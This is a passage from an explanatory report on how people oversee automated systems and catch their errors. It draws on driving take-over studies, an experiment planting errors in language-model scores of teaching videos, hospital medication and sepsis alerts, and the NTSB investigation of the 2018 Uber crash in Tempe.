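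All 21 crashes involved drivers from the group of 46 who reported high trust. None of the 26 drivers with low trust crashed, and neither did the four in between. The pattern is striking, but hindsight may explain part of it, because someone who has just driven into a balloon may account for the crash by saying that they trusted the car. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association.

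Neither instructing drivers nor requiring them to keep their hands on the wheel reliably prevented crashes. All the drivers had received instructions about the system's limits, which included objects in the lane as an example, and 60 of them had also received detailed classroom training. Yet almost all of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. The hands-on-wheel requirement didn't reduce crashes either, as 9 of 30 drivers crashed with it and 12 of 46 without it.

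This is automation bias in a physical task. The drivers could see evidence that the car was about to hit something, and many waited for it to avoid the collision. Victor and colleagues conclude that being engaged means understanding the need to act, and that drivers can look at a threat without understanding this. A newer simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, fits this account. Drivers who supervised automation with their hands off the wheel made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and closer to a collision, than drivers in manual driving.

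For conflict detection, the Volvo result is mainly a reason not to rely on a person to notice the problem unaided. It suggests that if a designer logged a conflict between the network and a rule without alerting the driver, assuming the driver was already watching the road, some drivers would watch the car make the mistake without intervening.

### What an early request changes

Pipkorn (2022), in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, reports that no driver crashed in the same kind of event if an automated car had issued a take-over request beforehand, a much better outcome than without a request. The experiment, described in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (2022), tested requests 18 and 9 seconds before a possible collision.

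The warning alone does not explain the result. Drivers in the earlier experiment were responsible for safety throughout, whereas drivers in this one were not responsible for the driving until the car requested help. The request therefore made it clear that they had to take over, and they were back in manual control before they had to avoid anything. Even the later request required a lot of distance, since a car at 70 km/h covers 175 metres in nine seconds. A monitor that detects the conflict only when the object comes into view can't provide that much notice.

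Drivers also need time after they take the wheel. Pipkorn found that for up to 15 seconds after a takeover request, drivers looked at the road ahead less than they did in manual driving. Some of those glances went to the instruments, where the car displayed its message. A request can thus lead drivers to look away from the situation they have to assess.

More warning isn't always better. Liang and colleagues describe the relationship between the time budget and the outcome as an inverted U. Outcomes improve when the budget exceeds the time the driver needs, then get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long. One reason is that drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. The review proposes an adaptive budget:

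time budget = predicted take-over time + buffer

If a driver holding a phone will probably need 4 seconds to take over and the designer wants a 4-second buffer, the car should alert the driver 8 seconds before it needs help. These numbers are invented, and the review gives no formula for the buffer. The car also has to know in advance that it will need help, and it can predict the end of a mapped area more easily than a misread sign.

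For extreme cases, such as a sleeping driver, experimenters give people a long time to respond and add a fallback. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, a simulator study from 2025, let participants sleep in a reclined seat. The car then raised the backrest, sounded a warning and gave them 30 seconds to take over before it stopped by itself. A driver who doesn't wake up therefore delays the trip but doesn't leave the car without control.

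### Reviewers who spot errors

Reviewers of machine answers usually have more time than drivers, but they are also tempted to accept what the machine proposes. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested this in *EduPanel* with a program that uses three language-model agents to score teaching videos. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing, without seeing the program's scores. They then saw each score with a written reason, rated their agreement with it from 1 to 5, and could change their own score.

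The researchers replaced some of the program's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original. They told the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. The main comparison uses 26 planted errors and 80 scores within one point of the reference.

| Experts' response | Planted errors | Sound scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement, from 1 to 5 | 2.73 | 3.85 |
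| Clear disagreement (a rating of 1 or 2) | 44% | 10% |
| Expert changed their own score | 21% | 17% |

The experts could tell bad scores from good ones, though far from perfectly. They caught larger errors more often, clearly disagreeing with 29% of the scores that were two points off and 55% of those four points off. They also caught undeserved praise (51%) somewhat more often than undeserved criticism (40%).

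Dong and colleagues emphasise that the experts often recognised a problem without revising their ratings. This may not have been a failure of oversight, because the experts had already given their own scores, and those who recognised a planted error would usually do best to keep their original score. Only about 66 of the 312 ratings on planted errors changed, and about 11 of those moved towards the false score. By that count, the planted errors misled the experts in about 4% of cases.

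A reviewer who can only accept or reject the machine's answer has no such protection. If acceptance is the default and the reviewer objects to 44% of the errors, the other 56% go through. Forming a judgement before seeing the machine's answer may matter more than skill at criticising it. Dong and colleagues cite Buçinca and colleagues (2021), who found that making people think for themselves at the moment of decision can reduce over-reliance. But a reviewer who judges first has to repeat the whole task, which removes much of the reason for automating it.

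The program also seemed to make the experts more accurate. On the 86 scores that the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the program's assessment. The true gain is probably smaller, because one researcher could see the program's comments when setting the reference scores. When the team used the experts' blind consensus as the reference instead, most versions of the calculation gave a gain of 0.08 to 0.10 points. No group scored the videos a second time without the program, so some of the improvement may come from scoring them twice.

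### When a person adds to the machine

In a review that pooled 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses appeared in decision tasks, and combinations did better in tasks that involved creating something. Combining the two tended to improve results when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better.

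If a machine is right 90% of the time, a person 80%, and the two together 86%, the person has gained from the help, but the organisation would have had more accurate decisions from the machine alone. Human intervention makes decisions less accurate than the machine's own whenever people overrule right answers more often than they correct wrong ones.

Unlike most of these experiments, an escalation system calls on a person only in selected cases. In the road sign example, the network was right 96% of the time overall but only 17% of the time when its reading broke the residential rule. A driver who can see the sign should easily do better than 17%. A fairer comparison is with a program that always rejects the network's reading in a conflict, which would be right in 25 of the 30 cases, or 83%. The average result in the review doesn't establish whether a driver could beat that.

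### When most alarms are false

When errors are rare, as with the unsafe driving plans discussed earlier, even a sensitive detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a network gives 100,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. A detector flags 95 of the errors, a recall of 95%, and also flags 2% of the 99,900 right answers, or 1,998 cases. Of the 2,093 flags the operator receives, only 95, or 4.5%, mark an error.

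Making the detector more sensitive would barely raise its precision, which would reach only 4.8% even if it caught all 100 errors. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% instead would raise precision to 49%.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* that about nine in ten participants answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) found in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that people responded more slowly when a smaller share of the warnings was genuine.

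In the example, an operator who answered flags only as often as they were real would answer about 95 of the 2,093. If the operator couldn't tell real flags from false ones, those 95 answers would catch only four or five errors. The system as a whole would then have a recall of about 4%, compared with 95% for the detector alone. Extending the pattern to alarms this unreliable is a guess, but clinicians do override many alerts in practice.

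Ignoring the flags may also be a mistake. With the costs used earlier, 100 for an error and 2 for a perfect review, each ignored flag has an expected cost of 4.5. This is more than the cost of a review, so the operator should answer every flag if there is time. People who match their response rate to an alarm's reliability don't account for the cost of a missed error.

Graded alarms could help by letting the operator direct the same effort to the flags most likely to be real. Suppose the system splits its 2,093 flags into 100 urgent ones, of which 60 are real, and 1,993 routine ones, of which 35 are real. The table assumes that, in each group, the share of flags the operator answers equals the share that are real.

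| Kind of flag | Flags | Real errors among them | Flags answered | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kind for everything | 2,093 | 95 (4.5%) | 95 | 4 |
| Urgent | 100 | 60 (60%) | 60 | 36 |
| Routine | 1,993 | 35 (1.8%) | 35 | fewer than 1 |

The operator answers 95 flags under both schemes but catches about 37 errors with graded flags, compared with 4 without. With grading, however, the operator misses almost every error behind a routine flag. Grading also works only if the score separates strong evidence from weak.

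Experiments give some support for graded alarms. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) had participants do a tracking task while monitoring a set of numbers for a signal. An alarm indicated how likely a signal was, through colour or synthetic speech. Such alarms could improve how people divided their attention without necessarily adding to their mental load. In a conflict detector, the conflict score could set the alarm level.

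### Does it help to show the broken rule?

A flag could also show which rule the answer broke, for example "residential street, limit 50". This should help, since the operator would know what to check, but direct experiments on such flags are hard to find. A good experiment would give several groups the same flagged cases and compare their decisions and response times. Some groups would see only the flag, some would also see the broken rule, and some would see a rule that didn't apply.

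Experiments on other kinds of explanation are somewhat encouraging. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies in which a total of 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve unaided and the explanation made the AI's answer easier to check. A short rule also makes the answer easier to check, because a driver can look up and see whether the street is residential.

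In EduPanel, one video on cell division placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one admitted not knowing enough to judge it. The program named the correct phase, which gave the experts a fact they could look up, whereas a low score alone would have left them to guess what was wrong.

The evidence against explanations helping is at least as strong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared AI advice with and without explanations on three sets of tasks. The advice improved people's performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found no significant effect of explanations across the experiments they pooled, and Dong and colleagues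 summarise earlier work as showing that explanations do not reliably fix over-reliance.

Driving experiments are not encouraging either. Zhang and colleagues found that take-over requests indicating where the hazard was did not shorten the average take-over time, though they may improve the quality of the response. The Volvo drivers in a sense knew the relevant rule, because their training had told them that the car might not handle an object in its lane. But they were told half an hour before they needed it, which is a weaker test than a message at the moment of conflict. *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* (Berger, Damm and colleagues, 2026) studies cues given at the moment of the request, which are closer to a flag that comes with a reason.

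These results are easier to reconcile if the value of an explanation depends on how easily the operator can check it. An explanation that only argues for an answer makes the answer more persuasive, while one that points to a visible fact gives the operator a way to reject the answer. The maze experiments support this distinction, but it remains a conjecture for flags about broken rules.

Most explanations in these experiments supported the AI's answer, whereas a flag that names a broken rule gives the operator a reason to doubt the network's. An operator who defers to explanations might therefore side with the rule too readily. In the newly built district described earlier, where the map was often wrong, the network was right in 86% of conflicts. There, the message "residential street, limit 50" could lead a driver to reject the network's correct reading. Naming the source and age of the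 map entry might reduce this risk.

The reason also takes time to read. At four words a second, a 12-word message takes three seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 42 metres. An analyst reviewing contracts has time for that, but a driver may be better off with a sound and a safe default action, then an explanation once the car has slowed down.

### The limits of simulators and volunteers

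It is unclear in which direction simulators bias results. Zhang and colleagues note that drivers may feel less at risk in a simulator and so respond less urgently. Pipkorn adds that researchers tend to stage critical scenarios in simulators, partly because staging them with real cars would be unethical, and that this can make automation look more harmful than it is. Her tests on a track and on public roads did not confirm the severe delays that simulator experiments had found after automated driving. Those tests also differed in what the car was assumed to be able to do, so the setting may not be the only cause of the different results.

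A test track has limits too. The Volvo drivers knew they were in a study, there was no other traffic, and a test leader sat behind them. They also used the automation for only half an hour. Someone who has commuted with a reliable system for two years may trust it more than they did, or may have learned where it fails. Errors by real drivers and remote assistants can show what happens after longer use, though without a controlled comparison.

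Volunteers also get more practice than real operators. In 92 of the 129 take-over experiments, the same people went through more than one condition, and drivers respond about one second faster the next time they are asked to take over. A real driver may go months before getting a first request. EduPanel's experts also saw errors often, because the researchers had altered 34 of the 120 scores (28%), and reviewers who see one error in a thousand may not check as carefully.

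Small samples of volunteers can't rule out rare failures, and neither can the small samples used to set thresholds. If 30 volunteers all respond safely to a request, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%. To show with 95% confidence that people fail on fewer than one request in 10,000, an experimenter would need about 30,000 requests without a failure. Each would have to be a participant's first request and unexpected, so the experimenter would need more than six times as many participants as in all 129 take-over experiments combined.

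## Field studies of alerts in hospitals

Researchers can use hospital records to study how thousands of clinicians respond to alerts over months or years of ordinary work, which they can't do in a simulator. Some alerts come from written rules, such as a warning that two drugs interact. Others come from learned models, such as a score for the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The software stores when each alert appeared, who answered it and what treatment they ordered next. Nearly all these alerts come from a rule or a model working alone, so the records show how clinicians respond to alerts in general, not how they respond to conflicts between rules and models.

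### Overrides of rule-based medication alerts

When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software checks the order against its rules and may show an alert. The doctor can change the order or override the alert by going ahead anyway. Across 34 studies, prescribers overrode 55% to 98% of drug-interaction alerts. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* cites a similar range, 46% to 96%, for rule-based systems.

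Physicians who override an alert may still follow its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined 7,098 alerts at a Saudi hospital. Physicians overrode 92% of them, most often saying that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). So in about 60% of the overrides, the physician claimed to be following the alert's advice. Some probably were, but others may have picked whichever reason closed the window fastest.

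Reviewers have to read patients' charts to tell justified overrides from missed warnings. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports such a review for primary-care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, where prescribers accepted 40% of 24,849 drug-interaction alerts between 2009 and 2011. The researchers took eight random overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, and judged 338 of the 496 (68%) appropriate. Of the other 158, 34 raised the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction, and 26 raised the risk of harm to the heart.

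If that sample were typical, prescribers would accept 40 of every 100 alerts, override 41 for good reason and wrongly override 19. They would act on about two-thirds of the alerts that deserved action, assuming every accepted alert did. The estimate is rough because the sample came from the heaviest overriders. The practices had also already screened out many unimportant alerts, so a larger share of overrides may be justified in a hospital that shows them all.

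Researchers often blame high override rates on alert fatigue. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, who reviewed 44 studies, note that fatigue is often linked to poor acceptance of alerts. But Ray and Wilson (2026) point out that there are no well-defined criteria for deciding whether fatigue is present. A 90% override rate could mean that tired doctors dismiss everything, or that careful doctors read every alert and find most of them irrelevant. To tell which, somebody also has to check which alerts were valid.

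Most studies find that computerised alerts improve prescribing, but *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* describes the effect of interaction checking on patients' outcomes as unproven.

### Learned medication alerts

A learned system can look for unusual orders instead of forbidden ones. MedAware, a commercial product, uses past records to estimate how likely an order is for a given kind of patient. As *Better medicine through machine learning* explains, it raises an alert when that probability is very small. MedGuard, another learned system, recommends diagnoses in its alerts, and a doctor may respond by adding one that was missing from the record.

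| System | Prescriptions | Alerts | Alerts that prescribers accepted or acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAware, hospital ward | 78,017 | 282 (0.4%) | 48% |
| MedGuard, earlier outpatient study | 52,654 | 1,409 (2.7%) | 61% |
| MedGuard, later prospective study | 438,596 | about 10,000 (2.3%) | 57% |

The MedAware row uses the counts in *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions*, which reports 135 stopped or changed prescriptions. The later MedGuard study gives MedAware's rate as 43%. Both that figure and the rate from the earlier counts are well above the acceptance rates of most rule-based systems. But acceptance means different things in different rows. For example, a doctor may respond to a MedGuard alert by adding a missing diagnosis to the record of a patient whose prescription was correct.

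In the earlier MedGuard study, reviewers judged only about 2% of the overrides appropriate, compared with 68% in the Harvard practices. Some difference is expected, because an override of a more precise alert is more likely to be a mistake. But the reviewers compared orders with a drug reference and standard guidelines, and a doctor who knew the patient may have had reasons found in neither source.

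Fewer alerts can also mean fewer corrections. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* describes a comparison at Sheba Medical Center in Israel between MedAware and the hospital's older rules. MedAware raised close to 100 times fewer alerts, which were five times more clinically relevant and caused over eight times as many prescribing changes. The last figure is presumably per alert, so if 48% of MedAware's alerts changed an order, about 6% of the rule-based ones did. For every 100 alerts and six changes from the rules, MedAware would then produce about one alert and half a change. MedAware makes far better use of doctors' attention, but a hospital that switched off its rules might lose most of the changes they caused.

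Chart reviews suggest that most of the learned alerts are valid. *Better medicine through machine learning* summarises one review in which three-quarters of MedAware's alerts were valid and three-quarters of the valid ones (about 56% of all alerts) were clinically useful. None of these figures measures how many errors the systems missed. If 1% of the 78,017 ward prescriptions had contained a serious error, the 135 changes would have corrected at most 17% of those errors.

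### Two sepsis alerts

Epic, which supplies hospitals with patient-record software, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. The first version was a simple statistical model that recalculated a risk score every 15 minutes. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on past hospital stays at the University of Michigan, counting a score of 6 or more as an alert.

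Five Johns Hopkins hospitals began using TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System. Before switching it on at each hospital, the developers set the alert threshold so that the system would have found 80% of past sepsis cases there. When an alert appears, a doctor or other senior clinician can open it, see the analysis and record whether the patient has sepsis. The TREWS column below covers April 2018 to March 2020.

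| | Epic version 1, Michigan | TREWS, Johns Hopkins |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits or stays screened | 38,455 | 469,419 |
| Share with sepsis | 7% | 2% |
| Share with an alert | 18% | 7% |
| Recall of the alert | 33% | 82% |
| Precision of the alert | 12% | 25% |
| Patients without sepsis who set off an alert | 17% | 5% |
| Alerts that a clinician evaluated | not reported | 53% within 1 hour, 73% within 3 hours, 89% in all |

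TREWS did better on every measure of detection. Its precision was higher even though sepsis was rarer among its patients. The comparison is loose because the two studies defined sepsis differently. Different definitions also explain why Epic reported much better figures for its own model. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher on the Michigan study says that Epic's analysis isn't wrong but relies on billing codes, which he considers too imprecise for defining sepsis.

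Recall also doesn't measure how much clinicians learn from an alert. The Epic model found 843 of Michigan's 2,552 sepsis cases, but all except 183 of those patients had received timely antibiotics. Those 183 were only about one in 38 of the patients with alerts.

One likely reason is that the model used antibiotics as an input when calculating risk, so it partly learned to recognise patients whose doctors already suspected an infection. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary on medical AI, reports that the model's success at identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 53% when researchers used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Agreement between such a model and a doctor is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

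The commentary also reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, compared with the 89% for TREWS. A better model may not be the only reason for the gap. According to the commentary, the systems also differed in how they fitted into clinical work and how much support the hospitals gave them.

### What the clinicians added

The TREWS records cover cases from the alert to the clinician's decision. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 10,644 of the patients whose alerts they evaluated, and 5,388 of those patients met the researchers' definition of sepsis.

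| | Alert alone | Alert that a clinician confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 31,591 | 10,644 |
| Precision | 25% | 51% |
| Recall | 82% | 55% |

Clinicians' review doubled the precision of the alerts but reduced recall by a third. Among the alerts they evaluated, clinicians confirmed about 71% of the real cases and dismissed about 75% of the false alarms. They did somewhat worse than the invented "careful reviewer" in the theory of detection, who confirmed 90% of real cases and dismissed 80% of false alarms, mainly because the clinicians dismissed more real cases. Some of those dismissals may have been right at the time, because the alert was about whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, while the researchers' label covered the whole stay. A doctor who dismissed an alert at noon could still treat the patient for sepsis that evening.

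In the same records, clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert promptly after a day with many alerts, which supports the idea of alert fatigue better than an override rate alone does. Emergency staff, and clinicians who had recently used the system, were each about 22% more likely than others to respond within three hours. Clinicians more often dismissed real cases of sepsis in the evening and at night, and when the patient lacked the usual symptoms or had other severe problems. An alert could help most in such cases, because the doctor is least likely to suspect sepsis without one.

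### Why fast answers go with better results

In the prospective outcome study of TREWS, Adams and colleagues (2022) compared sepsis patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. After adjustment for recorded differences between the patients, the median first antibiotic order came 1.85 hours sooner in the group with prompt confirmation. That group also had lower mortality and shorter organ failure.

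It's hard to tell how much of this the alert caused. A doctor who already suspects sepsis will confirm the alert and order antibiotics quickly, and might have ordered them just as quickly without it. Doctors are also more likely to confirm alerts for patients with clear symptoms, who may be more likely to survive anyway. The next table gives an invented example in which 10% of typical patients and 20% of unclear cases die, however fast anyone responds.

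| Patients | Alerts confirmed quickly | Deaths among these | Other alerts | Deaths among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 with typical symptoms | 480 | 48 | 120 | 12 |
| 400 with unclear symptoms | 160 | 32 | 240 | 48 |
| All 1,000 | 640 | 80 (12.5%) | 360 | 60 (16.7%) |

Mortality is four percentage points lower after a quick confirmation, even though quick confirmation prevented no deaths. If the record shows which patients had typical symptoms, researchers can compare patients with similar symptoms, and the difference in mortality disappears. They can't adjust for factors missing from the record, such as how ill a patient looked to an experienced nurse.

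Random assignment deals with this problem. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies. Only three measured effects on care or patients after an alert went live, and only one of those was randomised. In that trial, in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients in the group with learned alerts received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care. So alerts can speed up treatment, though by less than one might infer from comparing fast and slow responders.

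### The second Epic model

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that each hospital can retrain on its own patients' data. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They set the model's threshold in each system so that it found 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

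| Health system | Threshold (0 to 100) | Precision per visit | Alerts per case within 12 hours | Median lead over clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 13% | 35 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science | 29 | 26% | 26 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory | 37 | 25% | 22 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 21 | 3.2 hours |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site, and its performance fell only slightly when the researchers limited the analysis to scores from before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. This addresses the most serious objection to the first version. However, the thresholds range from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

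The two columns before the last differ so much because the model rescores every patient every 15 minutes. If every score above the threshold raised an alert, one patient could set off dozens. Wong and colleagues (2026) simulated a rule that silences further alerts on a patient for eight hours. The rule greatly reduced the number of alerts, but they note that it can't make the alerts more accurate.

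The model also has an equivalent of the "unknown" result. In a patient's first hour, it gives no reliable score without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before one was available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model's recall there falls from 60% to about 42%.

The researchers did not design the study to measure effects on patients, so it doesn't show whether the better model saves more lives.

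### When a rule and a model disagree

None of the alerts described so far was triggered by a contradiction between a rule and a model. But several hospitals have had both rules and models, and their arrangements show that such a trigger would be close to existing practice.

| System | How the two methods were combined | What raised the alert | Known response to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis at a TREWS hospital | The learned model replaced an older rule | First the rule, later the model's threshold | None measured |
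| Epic versions 1 and 2 | The old model kept running silently after the switch | The new model's threshold | None measured |
| MedAware in Boston | Researchers compared its alerts with those of the existing rules | An order with a very low probability | Chart review only |

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes the TREWS hospital, whose old rule triggered a pop-up when a patient met at least two criteria for widespread inflammation and one for organ dysfunction. If the hospital had kept the rule alongside TREWS, it could have called a doctor whenever only one of them raised an alert.

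The Boston comparison is the most informative because it counts one kind of disagreement. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that MedAware raised 10,668 alerts at two academic medical centres, and that the existing rules would not have raised 68% of them. Reviewers found about 80% of a random sample of all the alerts clinically valid, so MedAware clearly found problems that the rules missed. But the sample included alerts that the rules would also have raised, so the 80% doesn't show whether disagreement itself was a sign of error. To find out, reviewers would have to report the two groups separately and also check orders that only the rules had flagged.

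*Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* reports that Corny and colleagues proposed a hybrid for prescriptions that combines rules with a supervised model. A hybrid that merged both into one risk score would hide any disagreement between them. For heart tracings, the closest example is the 30-second rhythm check from the benchmark tests, which involved no clinicians. None of these studies includes outcomes for patients whose clinicians were alerted to a conflict between a rule and a model.

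A designer would also have to make sure the two methods check for the same thing. A model that predicts sepsis by tonight and a rule that finds no sepsis now can both be right, so they don't strictly conflict. MedAware checks whether an order is unusual, while an interaction rule checks whether it is dangerous. If doctors at a hospital often prescribe a risky pair of drugs, the rule will flag the pair and MedAware won't, but the lack of a MedAware alert isn't evidence that the pair is safe.

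Hospitals could test the trigger before showing its alerts to staff. The four Epic sites already computed two scores for the same patients while showing staff only one. A hospital could similarly run a rule in the background, log its disagreements with the neural network and have clinicians review a sample of charts. If the flagged cases contained enough errors to justify the reviews, the hospital could then show the alerts on randomly chosen wards.

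### More time than a driver has

A response that takes an hour can still help a patient, though it would be useless to a car. Clinicians evaluated nearly half the TREWS alerts after more than an hour or not at all. The second Epic model's median lead over clinicians was between 1.4 and 7.1 hours, so many late responses would still have come before staff acted on their own. However, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites evidence linking each hour's delay in sepsis treatment to a 4% rise in mortality.

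A doctor has more time than a driver to respond to an alert, and can use it to collect new evidence. A driver warned about a road sign can look at it once more before passing it, whereas a doctor can examine the patient, order a blood test and wait for the result. Two plausible but conflicting answers are therefore less of a problem in a hospital, as long as the test is quick and safe. The doctor is also already treating the patient, so nobody has to take over from a machine.

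Several people in a hospital can share the work of handling alerts. Wong and colleagues (2026) suggest that a bedside nurse or a team meeting could sort real alerts from false ones. At one large teaching hospital, pharmacists reviewed overrides of the most severe drug interaction alerts and sent recommendations to the prescribers. A second check can catch a warning that the first person dismissed, which is rarely possible in a moving car. Sharing the work can also leave each person assuming that someone else will respond, so the hospital has to decide who must answer an alert and by when.

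The patient record helps a clinician judge an alert, but the alert is often based on the same record. If a laboratory result is filed under the wrong name, the rule and the model will both use the wrong value, and a doctor who consults the record will see that value too. Only somebody who examines the patient or repeats the test is likely to find the mistake.

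## Investigated incidents with automated cars

Investigators have traced calls for help in real traffic from the car's sensor data to a person's response. They did so for a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025 and a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. Neither the investigators nor the companies have documented a conflict between a neural network and a rule as the reason for any of these calls. The incidents are therefore evidence about escalation: when the system alerted a person, what that person did, and whether it helped.

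### Tempe: an alert 0.2 seconds before impact

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the timeline of the crash from the car's data and cameras.

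| Seconds before impact | Label for the woman | Predicted path | Car and operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | none yet | none | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | Car travels at 71 km/h |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown | Switches between standing still and along the next lane | |
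| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | System detects an emergency and suppresses braking |
| about 1 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds and a gentle slowdown begins |
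| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Operator steers, at 63 km/h |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the system could not correctly predict her path. It normally predicted an object's path from its label and earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. It predicted that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane. The planning software therefore never received the information that one person was walking steadily across the road.

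The system also assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only near a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing elsewhere from a person's movement, but only while it kept labelling that person a pedestrian, and it never labelled the woman as one.

By the time the system predicted a collision, avoiding it would have required harder braking than the design allowed. In such cases the system suppressed braking for one second so that it could verify the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. But the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, the car still could not avoid the collision within its limits, and the design did not allow maximum braking just to lessen an impact.

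Removing the delay alone would have changed little, because the system also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking within the system's limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have lowered the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 56 km/h. With the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h, so preventing the crash would still have required an earlier warning.

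### Warnings the car could have used

The changing labels could have triggered human oversight. The heart-rhythm check in the benchmark tests fires when a label switches and then switches back. A similar check on the Uber car could have fired about 3.8 seconds before impact. An operator who responded in the average time from the take-over experiments would then have started braking about a second before impact. This would have slowed the car but perhaps not stopped it. If the car had braked automatically at 4 m/s² when the check fired, well within its limits, it would have stopped roughly 14 metres short of the woman.

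These calculations were made with hindsight. If the labels of harmless objects also switched often, the same check would have made the car brake constantly. The NTSB's timeline follows only one object, so it can't show how many false alarms the check would have raised.

The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking could have served as an independent check, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. The car would have avoided her in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

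Uber switched the Volvo system off because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other and because the brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. The second problem is close to a conflict between a neural network and symbolic rules, since two programs could respond differently to the same road, and Uber resolved it by disabling one of them. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for when each system takes priority.

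### The operator's part in the crash

The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any operator to use, since even the fastest average response in the take-over experiments was 0.69 seconds. The intended safeguard was the operator's own attention. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond.

The operator was looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked there for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no interaction. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators, and lack of measures against automation complacency,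 the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails.

About five months earlier, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. The company said that a new tablet had made it simple enough for one person to log events and watch the road, and that having one operator per car let it run more test cars. Cameras already filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings.

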